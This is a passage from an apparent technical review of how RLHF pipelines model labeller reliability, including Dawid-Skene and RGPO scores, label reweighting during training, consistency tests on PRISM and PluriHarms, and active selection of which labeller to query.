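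### What the labeller scores measure

The MultiPref scores have a mean of 0.646 and mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.8. With three options, a labeller whose answers are unrelated to the true preference scores one third, whatever mixture of answers they give. A labeller who is right about every clear pair but never calls a tie scores only two thirds, because the tie row counts as much as the other two. The mean therefore doesn't imply that labellers were wrong 35% of the time, and a typical score may depend more on how someone uses the tie option than on how carefully they read.

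Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores, below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had judged very few pairs. MultiPref's labellers made 184 judgements each on average, but someone with ten might have only two or three in one row of their table. Dismissing the lowest scorers would therefore mostly remove people whose reliability is still very uncertain.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) employed about 1,000 labellers for *HelpSteer2*, but the public data don't identify them. Huang and colleagues therefore scored positions in the data rather than individual people. They treated everyone listed first for a pair as one labeller, everyone listed second as another, and so on up to six. The six scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, which they take as a sign that the positions capture real differences in behaviour.

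The differences may come from the pairs. HelpSteer2's organisers normally had three people rate each answer, and added two more only if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. Contested pairs are therefore overrepresented in the fourth and fifth positions. Huang and colleagues found that ratings in the first three positions were higher and less varied, as this rule would produce.

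The HelpSteer2 results also raise doubts about what the scores contribute. RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.0 points for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen on HelpSteer2, where it couldn't distinguish between labellers, compared with 2.8 and 1.1 on MultiPref. If the gains depended on identifying reliable labellers, they should have been smaller on HelpSteer2. Shuffling the labellers' names in MultiPref and retraining would test this directly.

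Huang and colleagues also say that their scores allow for difficulty, so that someone who gets many ambiguous pairs isn't unfairly penalised. But the error table doesn't include difficulty, so the scores have the same weakness as counting agreements with the majority. Two labellers might each be right on 95% of easy pairs and 65% of close ones. If one gets only easy pairs and the other only close ones, the first will score higher, even if every true preference is known. Allowing for uncertainty about the true preferences doesn't fix this, because spreading a vote over several rows of the table reduces both the penalty for a wrong answer and the credit for a right one.

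The tie row offers some protection. If the method classes a close pair as a tie, the labeller's choice affects only that row, which makes up a third of the score however many pairs it contains. Close pairs that the method doesn't class as ties still lower the score.

GLAD, a model that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) discusses alongside Dawid and Skene's, does account for item difficulty. It uses the Boltzmann-rational formula but replaces β with an ability for each labeller and the utility gap with an easiness for each item. With an easiness of 2.94 for the easy pairs and 0.62 for the close ones, both labellers in the example get an ability of 1. However, it is hard to estimate a separate easiness for every pair from only four votes.

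### When the minority is consistent

A more fundamental objection is that the method assumes each pair has one true preference. Suppose seven labellers always prefer the longer answer and three always prefer the shorter one. The method counts the longer answer as truly better every time and the three labellers as wrong every time, even though they would always give the same answers if asked again.

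In the method's error tables, the three labellers always choose the opposite of the true preference, so the method counts each of their votes for a short answer as evidence for the long one. Their scores on clear pairs fall to zero, and the weighting step treats a seven-to-three vote as unanimous.

If a random four of the ten labellers judged each pair, as in MultiPref, a plain majority vote would favour the long answer on 67% of pairs, tie on 30% and favour the short answer on 3%. Dawid and Skene's method would favour the long answer on every pair.

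Such differences in taste are common in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied in *Diverging Preferences*. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one labeller strongly preferred the first answer and at least one strongly preferred the second.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied the method to labellers' judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Despite widespread disagreement among the labellers, the method gave one label a probability above 99% for 92% of the conversations in one collection and 98% in another. This happens because it treats votes as independent readings of a single fact. If 100 people, each with an accuracy of 0.7, split 60 to 40, the calculated odds in favour of the majority exceed ten million to one.

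Kohli also found in the error tables that labellers agreed with the method on only 50% to 61% of the conversations it labelled safe, compared with 78% to 83% of those it labelled unsafe. The method counts this as poor skill at recognising safe conversations, but some people may have stricter standards. Kohli admits that comparing the method's labels with the original votes can't show which are right.

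Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection, writing that their latent preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and is a statistical summary of varied opinions. This changes what the result means, but the calculation is the same. A vote against the summary still counts as an error, lowers the labeller's score and may count in favour of the other side. If the true preference is only a summary, the score measures how close a labeller is to prevailing opinion, and a low score is no reason to call that labeller unreliable.

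Their better defence is that RGPO drops many contested pairs as ties and gives others less weight. This helps when people disagree in no clear pattern, but not in the example of the seven and the three, where the method has already discounted the disagreement before it sets the weights. The test results can't settle the matter either, because a language model judged the answers and nobody asked the labellers whether they liked the trained model.

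Counting everyone equally doesn't necessarily serve the minority any better. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated one person who liked iced coffee and another who liked it hot. A model trained on their pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. Similarly, when a small language model was trained on simulated choices, half favouring short sentences and half favouring long ones, it wrote many sentences of medium length.

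Other methods keep the disagreement between labellers. *NUTMEG* (2025) extends Dawid and Skene's approach to groups of labellers and, according to *Beyond Consensus*, estimates a separate true label for each demographic group. This would help the three only if people who like short answers shared a group. Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models that predict a range of opinions about each answer. Given one pair of answers that labellers disagreed on and one that they agreed on, these models were 16 percentage points more likely to identify which was contested.

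### Reweighting each label during training

RGPO settles its labels and weights before training begins. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, keep revising them as the language model learns. Their method, originally called Latent Collective Preference Optimization, uses the same formula as Crowd-BT, with an accuracy, a, for each labeller. But p, the probability that the chosen answer really is the better one, now comes from the language model in training. The chance that a label is right is

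w = a·p / (a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p))

The program estimates a labeller's accuracy as the average of w over their labels, and adjusts the estimate slightly after each batch. One label per pair is enough because the language model provides a second source of evidence about each pair.

Under ordinary DPO, the push towards the labeller's choice is proportional to 1 − p, so the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability have the strongest effect. Under the new method, the push is proportional to w − p. The table shows the difference for a labeller with an accuracy of 0.9.

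| Model's probability for the labeller's choice | Chance that the label is right | Push under DPO | Push under the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The new method gives almost no weight to a label that the model rates as very unlikely. In one case, the request was to sort a text into a category and reply with only a number. The answer labelled as better gave the right number but then continued with a series of unrelated texts. The method estimated a roughly 4% chance that this label was right.

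On MultiPref, the length-controlled win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. These gains are a little larger than RGPO's, and dropping ties can't explain them, because the method keeps every pair and changes only the weights. But it isn't clear that the gains depend on knowing who gave each label. On another dataset, which came without labeller identities, Cao and colleagues gave every label the same accuracy and still gained 3.3 points with Llama and 7.0 with Mistral. The 7.0-point gain depends on starting the accuracy at 0.9. Starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave gains of only 2.4 to 2.9 points.

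The two methods also disagree about the same 227 people. RGPO's scores average 0.646, whereas most of Cao and colleagues' accuracies are close to 1, with a tail of low ones. Part of the gap comes from the scales, since guessing scores a third on one and a half on the other. But the accuracies also depend on their starting value, and most of them move closer to 1 as it rises from 0.80 to 0.99. Cao and colleagues prove that the starting value shouldn't matter if the language model's probabilities are exactly right, but no real model meets that condition. An organiser who used these numbers to set pay or dismiss people would therefore make different decisions depending on the settings.

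The minority in the earlier example would be treated no better here. As the language model learned to prefer long answers, it would assign lower and lower probability to the three labellers' choices, and their estimated accuracies would fall. Once a labeller's estimated accuracy drops below 0.5, w is smaller than p, and each of that labeller's votes for a short answer pushes the model towards the long one.

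## Labellers who contradict themselves: the PRISM and PluriHarms data

Unlike the three outvoted labellers, who always preferred short answers, some labellers may have no view on a pair but still have to choose an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that organisers should find out how often this happens before deciding how to weight anyone's answers. (The paper has also been titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.) Their evidence comes from two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which some people gave very different scores to identical or similar items.

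### Four kinds of answer

Researchers worried about inconsistent answers long before chatbots. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times, and found that on many policy issues the correlation was close to zero. He called such answers non-attitudes, meaning that people had no opinion but gave one anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Later research found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same.

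Ghafouri and colleagues sort labellers' answers into four kinds and suggest how to recognise each one.

| Kind of answer | What happens | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | The labeller has no view but answers anyway | Show the same item again later | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
| Preference built on the spot | The labeller judges by whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Ask the question more carefully |
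| Measurement fault | The labeller misreads the task or the item | Change the order; include items with obvious answers | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference | The labeller has a real view | Check that answers survive the other tests and fit the labeller's answers on related items | Train on it |

Repeat agreement works for scores as well as comparisons if we count two scores on a 100-point scale as matching when they differ by no more than, say, 15 points.

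None of these tests can detect a labeller who understands the question differently from everyone else. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "comforting" can still be perfectly consistent. Finding such people requires interviewing labellers or comparing how different groups answer particular items.

When a comparison is repeated, a careful labeller with no preference between the two answers is indistinguishable from one who is guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest calculating consistency for each item as well as for each labeller, which helps to tell the two apart. If most labellers contradict themselves on a pair, the cause is probably the pair, but if one labeller contradicts themselves on pairs that others answer consistently, the cause is probably that labeller.

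### Conflicting scores in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation. The person scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the person couldn't see. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two answers to each further message.

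Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored nearly identical material twice. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%. The total of 683 is doubtful because an appendix gives the number of similar pairs as 43,933, which would put the rate at 0.3%. Kirk and colleagues found an average difference of 5.8 points between one person's scores for identical content, so large contradictions seem to be uncommon.

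In 71 of the 136 pairs the texts differed slightly, and in another 21 the answers came from different models. In the remaining 44, someone had given conflicting scores to the same answer from the same model. The researchers read each case and asked, among other things, whether the answer was clearly good or bad and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

They classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as showing no real preference. In one, a person wrote "Hello", the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 cases (32%) looked like preferences formed on the spot. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive. Four cases (9%) were measurement faults, such as a score of 47 for a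 reply that only repeated the user's message. The last case was a genuine but unsettled preference.

The 57% applies only to these 44 cases, not to PRISM as a whole. The researchers picked only contradictions, and chatbots are most likely to give identical answers to greetings and thanks, which made up 18 of the 44. All 18 went into the "no real preference" category. Ghafouri and colleagues take this link between content and category as support for their scheme and as evidence against plain inattention. But they had already used the content to decide whether a preference was plausible, so a greeting that an inattentive labeller scored at random would have gone into the same category.

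The scores may not come from different occasions either. From the second message on, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model, and for a short message those answers could easily be identical. One of the 44 cases is a reply to "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person." It is unlikely that someone typed this in two separate conversations and got an identical reply. More likely, the person saw the same reply twice on one screen and scored the copies 63 and 85. Such a gap is not evidence about whether opinions last. It may arise because some people moved one slider and left the other in the middle. A score of exactly 50 appears in four of the nine PRISM examples that the researchers describe, which is a lot for a slider with hidden numbers.

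### Similar requests in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design, in which 100 Americans on Prolific each scored the same 150 chatbot requests once for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Because no request was repeated, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for requests with similar meanings and found seven pairs, which gave them 673 pairs of scores. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these (36%), and 91 of the 100 labellers had at least one such pair.

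Many of those differences are reasonable, because four of the seven pairs differ in substance. For example, one request asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and its partner asks for the same description with injuries. For these four pairs, the researchers counted only cases where the milder request scored more than 15 points higher, and found 31 among 392 (7.9%). One labeller gave the milder cat request 100 and the more graphic one 6.

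The other three pairs, in the researchers' judgement, make the same request in different words.

| Subject of the pair | Average score for each version | Labellers whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
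| All three | | 16.7% |

The reactor pair produced the most extreme case, a labeller who gave one version 100 and the other 0. Its two versions are also the least clearly equivalent of any pair. If people were reacting at random to the wording, the two averages should be about the same, but they are 14.9 points apart. One version is about ignoring alarms and the other is about maximising power output, and many labellers may have thought the first sounded more like sabotage.

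The way Li and colleagues produced the requests adds to this doubt. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting requests, rising in steps from harmless to plainly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. Two similar requests may therefore come from the same starting request, with one written to be more harmful than the other.

The app pair is better evidence, since its averages are almost equal and the individual differences go both ways. But its two versions still differ in content, since one says the weaknesses won't be exploited and the other asks for detailed steps. In another pair, Ghafouri and colleagues treated a stated safe purpose as a good reason for a lower score.

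They argue that inattention can't explain these results, because Li and colleagues had already removed eight people who failed any of three attention checks, and the rest clearly separated obviously harmful requests from harmless ones. But three checks are too few to rule out occasional lapses, since someone who lapses on a tenth of the items has a 73% chance of passing all three. The Goldman Sachs pair gives a rough idea of how much lapses matter. Neither version is harmful, so the five labellers in a hundred whose two scores differed by more than 30 points had probably lapsed. If lapses were as common on the other two pairs, they would account for only about a fifth of the large differences on those pairs. The rest could come from the wording, or from people's difficulty in placing a borderline request on a 100-point scale.

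Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, but the survey adds little, and two of its figures are hard to reconcile. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between two versions of a request, yet only about 13% of the people, or two of them, moved by 15 points or more.

### From scores to comparisons

PRISM and PluriHarms both contain scores, whereas most chatbot training uses comparisons. A labeller can be reliable at one but not the other. Suppose someone gives two answers 90 and 70 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Friday when in a worse mood. Each score dropped by 30 points, but the person prefers the same answer both days. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider adds noise to each person's scores.

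Some comparisons probably reflect no settled preference, given the 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and the unnoticed swaps in Wu's experiment, but we can't tell how many from the PRISM and PluriHarms data.

People can also be much more consistent than these examples suggest. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers scored how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. Every repeat score was within one point of the original. This standard is lenient, since someone choosing at random would meet it 52% of the time, but they would be very unlikely to meet it on every repeat. The same labellers agreed only modestly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance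 would produce). They seem to have had stable but different ideas of what "similar" means, and consistency tests can't detect such differences.

### Removing the least consistent labellers

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent labellers change the crowd's verdict. PluriHarms has no repeated items and only seven similar pairs, so they measured inconsistency in another way. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each labeller and each theme with at least five requests, they calculated

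inconsistency ratio = variance of the labeller's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same labeller's scores

A ratio near 0 means the labeller gives similar scores to everything in a theme. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the scores vary, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The more consistent half of the labellers rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between a labeller's ratio and average score was −0.65. When the researchers left out the less consistent labellers, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency is more than random noise because it makes verdicts more lenient.

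Strict labellers might look consistent only because they score nearly everything close to 100, which leaves little room for inconsistency. This would be a serious problem if the researchers had counted gaps of 15 points, but dividing by the labeller's own variance removes much of it. A labeller whose scores vary at random between 90 and 100 gets a ratio of about 1, the same as one whose scores vary at random between 0 and 100.

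The scale's upper limit of 100 can still distort the ratio within a theme. Suppose a labeller gives five requests on a severe theme scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five on a mild theme 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Both themes have a ratio of 0.27. A stricter labeller adds 20 points to every score, up to the limit. The ratio falls to 0.12 for the severe theme, where scores bunch at the top, but rises to 0.37 for the mild one, so the average drops only to 0.24. The limit may contribute to the correlation, but it probably doesn't explain one as strong as −0.65.

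Worse, the ratio penalises people for telling requests apart. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests of different harmfulness, so a good labeller's scores should vary within a theme. For example, two labellers might score five requests about children and five about money, with each set running from fairly harmless to fairly harmful. The first judges each request on its merits and gives 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 in both sets. The second reacts only to the topic, giving 90 to everything about children and 60 to everything about money. The first labeller's ratio is 1.1, which counts as having no clear preferences, and the second's is 0, which counts as perfect consistency. The second labeller's average score is also 25 points higher. People who react to an alarming topic will tend to give high scores even to harmless requests about it, and this alone could make "consistent" labellers look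 stricter.

Filtering by this ratio might therefore keep the less discerning labellers. Showing labellers some requests twice would show whether it does, because someone who judges each request on its merits would give it a similar score both times.

The 18.6% is also less striking than it first appears. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five labellers for each request and called it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The researchers don't say what the 18.6% is a share of, but the two sets of flips total 28, or 18.7% of 150, so the figure may combine them.

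Removing the consistent labellers changed nearly as many verdicts as removing the inconsistent ones. Any split into a strict half and a lenient half should have a similar effect. Here the two halves' averages are 13.2 points apart, so each half is about 6.6 points from the whole crowd's average, and PluriHarms has many borderline requests that a shift of that size can move across the line at 50. The changed verdicts show that the choice of labellers matters for close cases, but they don't show that filtering makes the verdicts better.

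### Screening by background

Ghafouri and colleagues found almost nothing that would help an organiser avoid inconsistent labellers when recruiting. They tried to predict the ratio from 14 characteristics, including age, education, income, politics and personal values, and none had a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level in PluriHarms. About half of the remaining variation was between themes, and only about a tenth was between labellers, so how inconsistent someone looks depends much more on the theme than on the person. The ratios also formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad labellers to remove.

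Labellers' backgrounds have a small influence on the scores themselves. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of abuse online gave higher harm scores, and that more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. Labellers' characteristics explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of them, compared with 27.3% for features of the requests.

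### Whether a better labeller model is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to the view that no new approach is needed, because a richer statistical model of labellers could allow for inconsistent answers as it does for other kinds of noise. But they argue that the usual models assume random errors that cancel out, whereas the errors they describe are systematic, because they follow the wording of an item or the design of the task. A better model would have to represent those patterns explicitly, and research on survey answers could suggest which ones to include.

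The statistician's case is strongest where people have no preference. If a crowd picks at random between two greetings, the Bradley-Terry model fairly describes the greetings as having equal utility, and Crowd-BT wouldn't rate the labellers as less reliable. But when each pair gets only one label, as in most chatbot training, a random pick looks the same as a confident choice.

Preferences that labellers form on the spot are harder to account for when the same wording sways most of the crowd. The 14.9-point difference between the two reactor requests could reflect a real difference in harm or a shared reaction to the phrasing. Any model that learns only from the scores would treat the difference as real, and would rate labellers as less reliable if the wording didn't sway them. This resembles the minority-taste problem, except that the majority here may have no considered view.

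The PluriHarms data also give some evidence that most people had real views. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when they gave it the crowd's average scores instead. If most people had answered without any real view, their own scores would have helped much less. Some of the improvement may only reflect how strict each person is overall, but that is also a stable trait that a labeller model could estimate.

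Ghafouri and colleagues propose dropping inconsistent labellers or multiplying their influence in training by a reliability score. They didn't train a reward model either way and call the effect an open question, so we don't know from this work whether filtering helps a chatbot. As a cheap first step, they recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 others in between, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget in their example. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough for a reliable estimate, although we would need about 60 to detect guessing on a fifth of pairs, according to the earlier audit calculation.

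A fair trial would train one reward model on data from the labellers with the highest repeat agreement and another on data from the same number of labellers chosen at random, then compare the two. For harm judgements, the two groups would also need to be equally strict. Otherwise the first model might learn to call more requests harmful, which would look like an improvement if the test rewards caution.

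## Choosing which labeller to ask next

An organiser who scores labellers during the work can use the scores to decide who gets the next question and which pair to show them. Researchers call this active learning. By contrast, dropping a labeller or giving their answers less weight only helps after the organiser has paid for the answers.

### Crowd-BT's selection rule

Chen and colleagues built such a rule into Crowd-BT, which gives each labeller an accuracy. The program keeps a range of plausible values for every utility and every accuracy. Before each question, it calculates how each possible answer would change those ranges, for every combination of two items and a labeller, and averages over the answers according to their probability. It then picks the combination with the highest

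expected gain = gain about item A + gain about item B + γ × gain about the labeller

Each gain is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new set of beliefs has moved from the old one.

A comparison gives a lot of information about the items when their utilities are uncertain and the labeller seems accurate. It gives the most information about the labeller when that person's reliability is very uncertain but the order of the pair is nearly certain. Such a pair works like a known-answer question, without anyone having to write one.

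The setting γ controls how much of the budget goes to testing labellers. At 0, the program chooses questions only for what they reveal about the items, and at 1 it follows the textbook rule. Chen and colleagues suggest setting γ to 5 for a small budget and 10 for a large one, or starting high and halving it after each quarter of the budget.

With 491 texts and 624 labellers, there are 75 million combinations of a text pair and a labeller to consider before every question. To make this manageable, the program uses approximate formulas that update only the estimates for the two texts and the one labeller involved. Choosing the pair first, and then the person likely to do best on it, takes less computation. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews many methods of this kind. Some ask several people at once or account for what they charge, and one also picks the labeller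 predicted to do worst, so that the expert can teach them.

### Too little testing and too much

In a simulated crowd with an average accuracy of 0.667, Chen and colleagues started the program with the assumption that nearly every labeller was good. With γ at 0, the ranking improved quickly and then got worse as more answers came in, because the program had tested too little and kept giving pairs to bad labellers. With γ at 30, the program used most of the first few hundred questions to test labellers, and the ranking improved slowly. With γ at 5, it did much better than choosing at random.

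Testing labellers helps less when the crowd is more accurate. Raising γ from 0 to 5 increased the ranking's average accuracy over the whole run from 0.734 to 0.770 in the crowd just described, but lowered it from 0.841 to 0.837 in a crowd whose labellers had an average accuracy of 0.909.

To test this on human answers, Chen and colleagues returned to the 12,728 judgements of reading difficulty and let the program choose which to use next. The best accuracy with all the judgements was 68.4%. The table shows how many judgements each setting needed to come close to that accuracy.

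| Share of the best accuracy | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

With 400 judgements, about 3% of the labelling cost, the program reached 90% of the best accuracy. That means it scored 61.6%, compared with 68.4% for the best ranking and 50% for a random order of the texts, so it got only 63% of the way from a random order to the best one. Getting 93% of the way (bottom row) took 1,400 judgements, or 11% of the cost, which is still only a fifth of what random choice needed.

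Learning about labellers contributed little to the 3% figure, which came from the run with γ at 0. With only 400 questions for 624 labellers, there was little chance to learn about each one. Extra testing helped only in the bottom row, where it cut the number of judgements from 1,850 to 1,400. Most of the saving therefore seems to have come from choosing good pairs. The experiment also used answers that people had already given. In a live project, the labeller the program selects may be asleep or may have left the platform.

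### When mistakes are informative

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less rational labeller can be more informative than a more rational one, so the most reliable labeller is not always the best one to ask. A labeller who never errs picks the harder of two texts every time, whether it is slightly harder or far harder, so their answers show which text is harder but not by how much. A labeller who sometimes errs does so more often when the gap in difficulty is small, so their error rate shows how big the gap is.

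A formula in the survey of RLHF by Liu and colleagues makes this precise. For a labeller with rationality β who picks the better item with probability p, the information that one answer gives about the utility gap is

β² · p(1 − p)

A higher β increases the first factor but also makes the answer more predictable, which shrinks the second.

| Utility gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
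| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 4.92 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | under 0.0001 |

For a gap of 1, the labeller with a β of 2 is the most informative of the four. A hundred of their answers would give the gap a standard error of 0.15, compared with 0.23 at a β of 1 and 0.25 at a β of 5. The labeller with a β of 5 is right 99.3% of the time, so there is an even chance that all hundred answers will be correct, in which case any sufficiently large gap would fit them well.

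Barnett and colleagues compared ways of choosing a labeller in a simulated restaurant guide. The program had to learn how much cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness matter by asking which of two random restaurants was better. It could choose among 21 simulated labellers whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Picking the labeller whose answer should most reduce the expected error worked better than always asking the most rational labeller, choosing one at random, or always asking one with a β of 1. The program started with highly rational labellers, who quickly established which restaurants were better, then moved to less rational ones as it began to need information about how much better they were.

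The labellers in this simulation were more reliable than the term "less rational" suggests. The restaurants' scores typically differed by around 30 points, so even a labeller with a β of 1 would make mistakes only on unusually close pairs. The program was also given every β in advance, and without them it could have estimated only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

The finding also requires that mistakes come from the difficulty of the pair, so it doesn't justify hiring careless people. Suppose one labeller has a β of 1, and another has a β of 2 but flips a coin on 40% of pairs. Both pick the better item about 73% of the time when the gap is 1. An answer from the first carries 0.20 units of information about the gap, but one from the second carries only 0.08, because coin flips don't depend on the gap.

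Organisers who only want texts in order of difficulty don't need to know the sizes of the differences between them, so they can use the labeller who never errs. That labeller's choices still reveal something about sizes when items share features. If the labeller prefers one extra point of cleanliness to two extra points of spiciness, a point of cleanliness is worth more than twice as much as a point of spiciness.

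### Deciding whether to ask at all

Asking a question takes time and money, so sometimes it is better to act on what one already knows. Freedman and colleagues built this choice into Active Teacher Selection (ATS), published in its final form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They describe the problem as a "hidden-utility bandit", a variation on the classic problem of a gambler who looks for the best of several slot machines and sees every payout. Here, each machine hands out an item, and the program observes the item but not its utility. To learn about utilities, it must give up a turn and pay a labeller to compare two random items. Labellers have the same utilities but differ in their rationality and fees. The aim is to collect as much utility as possible, with later turns counting for less.

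In the paper's main example, a program recommends AI conferences to a student. On each turn it either recommends a conference, from which the student reads one random paper, or asks a professor which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. Suppose papers about applications are worth 8, benchmarks 5 and theory 1. A conference with 80% applications and 20% theory is worth 6.6 per paper, and one with 20% applications and 80% benchmarks is worth 5.6. If applications were worth only 6, the second conference would be better, at 5.2 per paper compared with 5.0, although the three kinds of paper would still rank in the same order. The program must therefore take into account the sizes of the gaps between their values as well as the order.

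ATS assigns a probability to each possible set of utilities and each possible mix of papers. Before each turn, it simulates many possible futures for every available action and takes the action with the highest average total. For turns beyond the detailed search, it assumes it will keep using whichever conference looks best. A question is worth asking if the answer is likely enough to improve later recommendations.

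Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of the problem 25 times each, for 1,000 turns, with three simulated professors who charged nothing and had rationalities of 0, 0.01 and 50. ATS earned more than simpler programs that explored for 50, 100 or 200 turns and then stuck with one conference. ATS queried the professors less at the start but kept querying them throughout. When ATS could choose only when to query, and the professor was picked at random, it recommended all three conferences about equally and usually failed to find the best one.

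These rationalities make the choice of professor very easy. With a gap of 3, the professor with a rationality of 0.01 is right 50.75% of the time, which is practically guessing, and the one with a rationality of 50 almost never errs. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the noisy professor will sometimes be the more informative one, as in the work of Barnett and colleagues. But that professor would have to answer about 40,000 questions to distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 1. The experiment shows that avoiding two guessers helps, but not how much ATS would gain in a crowd whose members differ moderately. The simpler programs were also handicapped because they relied on the professor with a rationality of 0.01, so it is hard to explain how they still recommended the best conference about twice as often as a program choosing conferences at random.

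In the second experiment, a program tests vaccines, and the "labellers" are three kinds of COVID-19 test. On each turn, the program either pays for a test or gives a patient one of two vaccines, or no vaccine, and sees the symptoms. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists the values used.

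| Test | Rationality | Price | Price in units of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 | 0.006 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | $42 | 0.21 |
| PCR test | 2.54 | $62 | 0.31 |

Vaccine A was worth 7.5 per patient, vaccine B 5.75 and no vaccine 5.0. ATS and the programs with a fixed period of exploration all identified vaccine A as the best, but the fixed-period programs spent more on tests. A program that chose among the three options at random and never ran a test earned slightly more than ATS, but could not identify the best vaccine.

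The prices can't have had much influence, because testing for a turn means giving up a patient worth at least 5, while the fee is at most 0.31. Freedman and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on cost with the professors. When they raised the fees the professors charged for answers, ATS asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference.

The simulated tests were also far more reliable than real ones. At a utility gap of 1, tests with the three rationalities would be right 59%, 79% and 93% of the time. But the gap between a patient without symptoms and one with a fever was 7.5, so the antigen test would err about once in 20,000 uses when comparing them.

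An organiser would have to estimate each labeller's β before using ATS. Freedman and colleagues tried this with two simulated labellers, whose true values were 0.01 and 1, and report a mean squared error of 0.061, which they consider accurate. However, they rescaled the estimates to make the higher one exactly 1, so nearly all of the error is in the lower one. The lower estimate was typically off by at least 0.25, enough to make a labeller who is guessing look moderately useful.

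### Labellers who know one subject better than another

Both Crowd-BT and ATS give each labeller a single score. Suppose Ana answers 95% of programming questions and 60% of medical ones correctly, while Ben answers 70% of programming questions and 85% of medical ones correctly. If 80% of past questions were about programming, Ana's overall score is 88% and Ben's is 73%. A program that goes by the overall score will send the next medical question to Ana, although Ben is far more likely to get it right. If Ben gets no more medical questions, the program will never collect the data it needs to correct this.

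In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the question. They simulated four labellers, each most discerning in one region of a task and less so further from it. The labellers compared short recordings of a simulated machine that was learning either to balance a pole on a cart or to walk. The table shows the average final reward over five runs.

| Who answered | Which pairs they saw | Balancing | Walking |
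|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeller | Pairs the reward model was unsure about | 396 | 259 |
| Most expert labeller for the pair | Pairs the reward model was unsure about | 756 | 890 |
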